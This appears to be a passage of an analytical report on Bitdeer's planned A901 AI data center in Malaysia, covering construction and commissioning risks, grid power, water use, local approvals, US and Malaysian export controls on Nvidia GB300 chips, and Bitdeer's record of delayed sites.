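The last months of a data center project go mostly into testing. Engineers check each pump, generator and breaker, then run the halls with large electric heaters in place of computers. They cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over. In a liquid-cooled hall, contractors also have to flush the pipes, since debris could block the narrow channels in the metal plates that cool the chips. A fault at this stage can delay the project by weeks, especially if it involves a part that takes a long time to arrive.

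High-voltage transformers and switchgear often take more than a year to arrive, so for A901 to open on time, its owner must have ordered them well before Bitdeer signed in October. Bitdeer says late deliveries of "key electrical components" at its own site in Massillon, Ohio, delayed 21 MW of mining capacity until at least the third quarter of 2026.

Developers in Malaysia save time by ordering parts of a building as factory-made modules. DayOne (2026), a Singapore-based developer with two campuses in Malaysia, has shown models of prefabricated units for generators and air cooling. It is unknown whether A901's owner builds this way.

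The staged handover reduces the risk. If the owner delivers a third of the site on time and the rest a quarter late, Bitdeer can still start on a block about the size of A201. It would miss its published date but could begin earning revenue.

A new building in Malaysia needs a certificate of completion and compliance before anyone can occupy it. The project's own architect or engineer issues the certificate after the utilities and the fire department have signed off. For A901, that certificate would be much better evidence of progress than a statement that construction is on schedule.

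### Why so many companies build in Malaysia

Singapore is the region's main hub for data and finance, but it is short of land and power. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has allowed only limited additions since 2022. Johor is close enough for data to reach Singapore in well under a millisecond. Its land is cheaper, and peninsular Malaysia had spare generating capacity. Malaysia also attracted AI companies because US rules did not require a license to send Nvidia's best chips there.

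Cushman & Wakefield, a property consultancy, counted 1,039 MW of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, including 602 MW in Johor. A901's 67 MW equals about 6 percent of the national figure. The 223.3 MW that Bitdeer has secured but not opened in Malaysia equals 21 percent, although the consultancy may measure capacity differently and some of Bitdeer's sites may not have been under construction by then.

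Some of Bitdeer's rivals are signing larger deals. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* that OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian developer of AI data centers, for dedicated computing at two Malaysian sites. OpenAI will be an anchor customer, a large early tenant whose commitment helps a developer finance the rest. Although the deal went to a competitor, it is evidence of the demand Bitdeer needs, because an AI lab of OpenAI's size could fill A901 by itself.

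Aolani, another cloud company from Singapore, has signed letters of intent for 500 MW across several Malaysian sites, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). That would raise its planned capacity in the country from about 80 MW committed in 2026 to as much as 580 MW. At A201's density, the additional sites would hold about 212,000 GPUs, more than seven times the estimate for A901. Much of this capacity may never open, since letters of intent are rarely binding.

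Aolani expects operations to begin in the second half of 2027. A901 therefore has a lead of a few months at best, and a two-quarter delay would bring it to market at the same time as a much larger competitor. Aolani has a similar plan to supply GPUs and run them in buildings designed for AI, so it will compete with Bitdeer for chips, engineers and customers.

### Electricity

The national grid can easily supply one more site of this size. If A901 draws 84 MW at full load, as estimated earlier, it will add about 0.4 percent to peninsular Malaysia's peak demand of more than 20,000 MW. The local connection will be harder. A site this large normally needs its own high-voltage substation, and the utility may have to strengthen the lines that feed it.

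In 2023, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the main utility in peninsular Malaysia, introduced a faster process that aims to connect data centers in about 12 months. On that schedule, a site that needs power in the first quarter of 2027 should have had its supply agreement by early 2026. A901's owner presumably had one when Bitdeer signed, though neither company has published it.

Malaysia's data centers have reserved far more power than they use. By the second half of 2025, TNB had signed agreements to supply them with roughly 6,000 MW, while completed sites were drawing less than 1,000 MW. Some of the difference is normal, because customers fill a new site gradually. But if many sites reached full load together, as AI sites can do soon after opening, Malaysia would need new power plants and lines sooner than planned. This shortage is a bigger concern for sites opening in 2029 than for A901.

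Large operators are securing their own electricity supplies. In June 2026, DayOne signed contracts with two TNB companies for about 1.5 gigawatts of solar panels and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries, in addition to a 21-year, 500 MW agreement from 2025. It used the Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme, which lets companies buy green electricity directly from developers of solar farms and similar projects.

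The panels would produce 1.5 gigawatts in full sun, but would average about 240 MW over nights and typical Malaysian weather, enough for nearly three sites like A901. The batteries could run A901 alone for about 26 hours. A contract like this can protect an operator from price increases and satisfy customers with climate targets, but it does not replace the grid connection or speed up its delivery.

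Electricity prices for data centers rose in July 2025, when Malaysia changed its tariffs and put the largest users into their own price categories. Analysts estimated at the time that data centers would pay 10 to 14 percent more. The average base price across all users is 45.4 sen per kilowatt-hour until the end of 2027, or about $110 per megawatt-hour at 4.1 ringgit to the dollar. At that price, A901's electricity would cost about $7 million a year more than the $74 million assumed in the cost model above, a small amount compared with the price of the chips.

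The new tariff charges large users for their maximum demand as well as the energy they use, so a half-empty hall would save less than half of its electricity bill if a few hours of heavy use set that maximum. A separate monthly adjustment passes changes in fuel costs on to customers. It is unknown whether Bitdeer or the building's owner pays these costs at A901.

### Water and local approvals

A901 could use a great deal of water or almost none, depending on how it is cooled. Cooling towers evaporate about 1,500 liters of water per megawatt-hour of heat, so if A901 removed all 67 MW of heat that way, it would evaporate 2.4 million liters a day. The towers must also regularly drain some water to stop minerals from building up, which would bring the total to about 3 million liters a day, as much as roughly 13,000 Malaysians use at home. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, use almost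 no water but need more electricity on hot days. Because the GB300 tolerates warm coolant, dry coolers are a realistic choice even in Malaysia.

Water is a political issue in Johor, where data centers compete with homes for treated water. The state has encouraged operators to use reclaimed wastewater instead. In November 2025, a state official said Johor would no longer approve data centers in the two lowest of the industry's four tiers, because of their water use. The tiers measure how well a site keeps running during faults and maintenance, so they are a crude way to limit water use. The rule would not obviously affect A901, since large cloud customers usually want a site in the third tier or above.

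Developers in Malaysia get land and planning permission from the state and the local council, while federal bodies regulate electricity and water supply. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to screen data center proposals, and it rejected four of the first 14. The federal government published planning guidelines for data centers the same year, and the trade and digital ministries lead a task force that coordinates policy.

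It isn't known which Malaysian state A901 is in, so it's unclear which local rules apply. But a building due to open in early 2027 should already have passed the stages at which an authority can easily refuse it. Stricter screening mostly affects projects that haven't started. It could help Bitdeer by making finished space scarcer, though that would also make a replacement harder to find if A901 had problems.

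### Getting the chips

Bitdeer had procured more than 100 GPU racks by October, according to EconoTimes. Its two smaller Malaysian sites, A102 and A201, need about 184 GB300 racks between them, or about 146 if Bitdeer equips only the part of A201 that customers had committed to by the end of September. Unless the number procured is well above 100, none of those racks are available for A901.

Bitdeer apparently had no customer for A901 by early December, so under its own policy it should not have ordered the site's chips. Before a manufacturer can begin to fill the order, a customer has to sign and probably prepay, and Bitdeer then has to arrange a loan. If racks took six months to arrive, Bitdeer would have to order the last of them by about the end of December 2026 to have them in the building at the end of June. A customer who signed in March would get its racks in September.

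Bitdeer could order early and accept the risk, or find a supplier with racks in stock. Nvidia's move to newer systems may also help, since demand for the GB300 could ease as large buyers switch to Vera Rubin. But Bitdeer may also be tempted to redesign the campus for the newer systems, as it did at Wenatchee. In its May update, it still planned to begin there with a GB300 cluster and finish in the fourth quarter of 2026. Two months later, it chose to redesign the site for newer GPUs.

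### Who needs permission to use them

US export rules apply to Nvidia's best chips wherever the server is built. The main rule dates from October 2023 and covers data center chips that score 4,800 or more for total processing performance. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A GB300 GPU does about 15,000 trillion operations a second in the four-bit FP4 format, so it scores about 60,000, more than 12 times the threshold.

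Under that rule, exporters need a US license to send such chips to China and a few dozen other countries, but not to Malaysia or Singapore. They also need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips will stay in Malaysia. Bitdeer is headquartered in Singapore, so it should not need a license to put GB300s in A901.

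Malaysia added its own control in July 2025. Anyone who exports US-origin AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through the country, needs a permit from the trade ministry and must give at least 30 days' notice. Chips that a company imports and keeps in Malaysia do not need a permit.

The table gives the position under the rules in place at the start of 2026.

| Activity | US license | Malaysian permit |
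|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer brings GB300s to A901 | No | No |
| A Chinese company puts its own GB300s in rented space | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company uses Bitdeer's GB300s remotely | Generally no | No |
| Bitdeer moves racks from Malaysia to another country | Depends on the destination and buyer | Yes |

The choice between cloud services and hosting also has legal consequences. A Chinese company could rent computing at A901 from Bitdeer, but it would need a license to install the same racks there itself, because the US rules control who receives the chips and a remote user does not receive them.

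Military uses are an exception. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 guidance that a license may be necessary when a supplier knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train AI for a Chinese party, and that the model will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider in Bitdeer's position therefore has to know who its customers are and roughly what they are doing.

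Chinese companies have used remote access. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Aolani. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over such remote use. Such restrictions would not stop Bitdeer from opening A901, but they would remove some of the customers most interested in Malaysian capacity. Bitdeer has not named its cloud customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of its business they would affect.

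US policy has changed quickly in the past, and some of the proposals would have blocked a site like A901:

- In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licenses for most of the world. It limited Malaysia, for most buyers, to chips with a combined score of 790 million through 2027. A full A901 would score about 1.7 billion, more than twice the allowance for the whole country. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.
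- In July 2025, Bloomberg reported a draft rule to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, out of concern that smugglers were sending chips on to China. Malaysia announced its export permit ten days later.
- In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for sales of somewhat older chips to China. The GB300 is too powerful to qualify.
- In March 2026, the department withdrew another draft rule on AI chip exports before publishing it.

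Smuggling is a real concern. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. A Singapore company that orders hundreds of racks for Malaysia can expect suppliers to ask for proof of where the racks will stay, and those checks take time even when the company needs no license.

Bitdeer's August list of risks did not name export rules, and referred investors to its annual report for further risks. For A901, a new license requirement would do the most damage if it came after Bitdeer had taken the building but before the racks arrived, because the company could owe rent on a hall it could not equip.

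### Installing 395 racks

Each GB300 rack arrives nearly assembled, but a crew still has to move it into position, connect the power and coolant, check for leaks, and test the 72 GPUs and the links between them. The racks then have to be networked together. Each GPU has its own connection to the network between racks, so A901 would need about 28,400 cables just to reach the first layer of switches. Networks of thousands of GPUs usually have at least two layers, and a second full layer would bring the total to about 57,000. If 1 percent of those links failed at first, technicians would have to find and fix about 570 faults.

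Bitdeer plans to get 128 systems working at A201 in three months, or about 43 racks a month. At about that pace, A901's 395 racks would take a little over nine months. To finish A901 within three months of the last handover, Bitdeer would have to start on the early stages as soon as they are handed over or work much faster than at A201. More crews would help, because they can work in separate halls, but few engineers have experience with these systems.

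The work also overlaps with work on A102 and A201, which are due to open in the same six months that A901's space becomes available. Together the three sites would hold about 579 GB300 racks, and Bitdeer had put only two GB300 racks into production by the end of May 2026.

Bitdeer has some experience of growing quickly. It went from 584 GPUs in September 2025 to 4,184 in April 2026, or about 500 a month, but added only 144 more by September. A901 would take almost five years to fill at 500 a month, though this understates how fast Bitdeer could fill it, since a single GB300 rack adds 72 GPUs and the earlier fleet included smaller servers. However, Bitdeer seems to rent some of its existing capacity from other companies, so it may not have installed all of those GPUs itself.

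Bitdeer's earlier deployment of the GB200 should help, because the GB300 has nearly the same rack design. Bitdeer was already planning for the GB300 when it announced that deployment. Nvidia and the server manufacturers can also send engineers, and customers often do some of the final testing because they want to run their own software on the racks before accepting them. If A102 and A201 open on time, that will be the best evidence that Bitdeer can open A901 on time.

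### Has Bitdeer met its earlier dates?

In October 2025, Bitdeer expected to operate more than 200 MW of IT capacity for AI by the end of 2026, most of it in data centers it owned. Its most optimistic scenario, a run rate of more than $2 billion a year, depended on filling all 200 MW with its own GPUs.

Bitdeer will miss that target by a wide margin. The 4,328 GPUs it had in September 2026 probably use between 5 and 10 MW, at most 5 percent of what it planned. Its run rate is about as far behind. If the first phase of its site in Tydal, Norway, opens by the end of December, it will add about 60 MW of IT capacity, bringing the total to only about a third of the plan.

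Most of the shortfall comes from Tydal. Bitdeer expected to finish converting the larger of its two mining facilities there in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would provide 164 MW of IT capacity, four-fifths of the 200 MW. In its update for December 2025, Bitdeer reported that it was still working on planning and design (Bitdeer, 2026). In March, it hired a Norwegian contractor and said the whole 180 MW site could be complete "as early as December 2026" (Bitdeer, 2026). By the end of July, it had divided the site into three phases, with the last due in the second half of 2027.

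Revenue fell short partly because Bitdeer chose to lease the first two phases at Tydal to Volta instead of buying GPUs for them. The missed $2 billion is therefore weaker evidence about Bitdeer's ability to deliver than the missed construction dates.

The record at individual sites is mixed. The dates below are for power or a completed data center, except where the table says otherwise.

| Site | Earlier date | Latest date | Bitdeer's explanation |
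|---|---|---|---|
| Tydal, Norway | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 to second half of 2027, in phases | Not stated |
| Knoxville, Tennessee | Q4 2026 and Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Redesign for larger customers |
| Wenatchee, Washington | Q4 2026 | No date | Redesign for newer GPUs |
| Clarington, Ohio | Q2 2027 | No date | Legal action by a neighboring company |
| Massillon, Ohio | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 for the last 47 MW | Late electrical parts and fire damage |
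| Fox Creek, Canada | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 | Not stated |
| Weathersfield, Ohio | Q1 2029 | Q4 2028 | Not stated |
| A102, Malaysia | Q4 2026 | Q1 2027 | Not stated |
| A201, Malaysia | Q1 2027 (handover) | January 2027 (ready), April 2027 (in service) | No delay |
| A901, Malaysia | Q1 and Q2 2027 (handover) | No later date | No delay announced |

Of the nine sites with an earlier date for comparison, seven have slipped at least in part, one has kept its date, and one is now due sooner. The most informative delays are at Knoxville and Clarington, which both slipped despite having a confirmed supply of electricity. Knoxville's first phase slipped by three quarters between the May and July updates because Bitdeer changed the design. At Clarington, the local utility had confirmed that all 570 MW would be available by the end of September 2026, but the dispute with the neighbor may affect both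 the power and the construction.

Bitdeer owns most of these sites and has to design and build them itself, while at A901 it is a tenant. It can't easily redesign the building, and the owner presumably had the land and permits before Bitdeer signed. Bitdeer's other Malaysian sites are therefore a better comparison, and they have done better so far. A201 has kept to its schedule. A102 has slipped by about a quarter: Bitdeer's July list expected usable power in the fourth quarter of 2026, but by September The Energy Mag gave the first quarter of 2027. Neither building has opened yet, so their progress is only modest evidence about A901.

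Combining a delay like A102's with different installation speeds gives a range of dates for A901. These dates assume that the handover begins in mid-February and that chips are available when each hall is ready, which is optimistic without a customer.

| Case | Last space received | Last racks in service |
|---|---|---|
| On time, with all racks working three months after the last handover | End of June 2027 | End of September 2027 |
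| On time, with racks installed at A201's pace | End of June 2027 | Late November 2027 |
| One quarter late, with all racks working three months after the last handover | End of September 2027 | End of December 2027 |
| One quarter late, with racks installed at A201's pace | End of September 2027 | Late February 2028 |

Even in the slowest of these cases, A901 would be finished in the first quarter of 2028, Bitdeer's deadline for its 350 MW target. But in every case, a customer that needs computing in the summer of 2027 would get only part of A901, and by the end of that year it could have other Malaysian sites to choose from.
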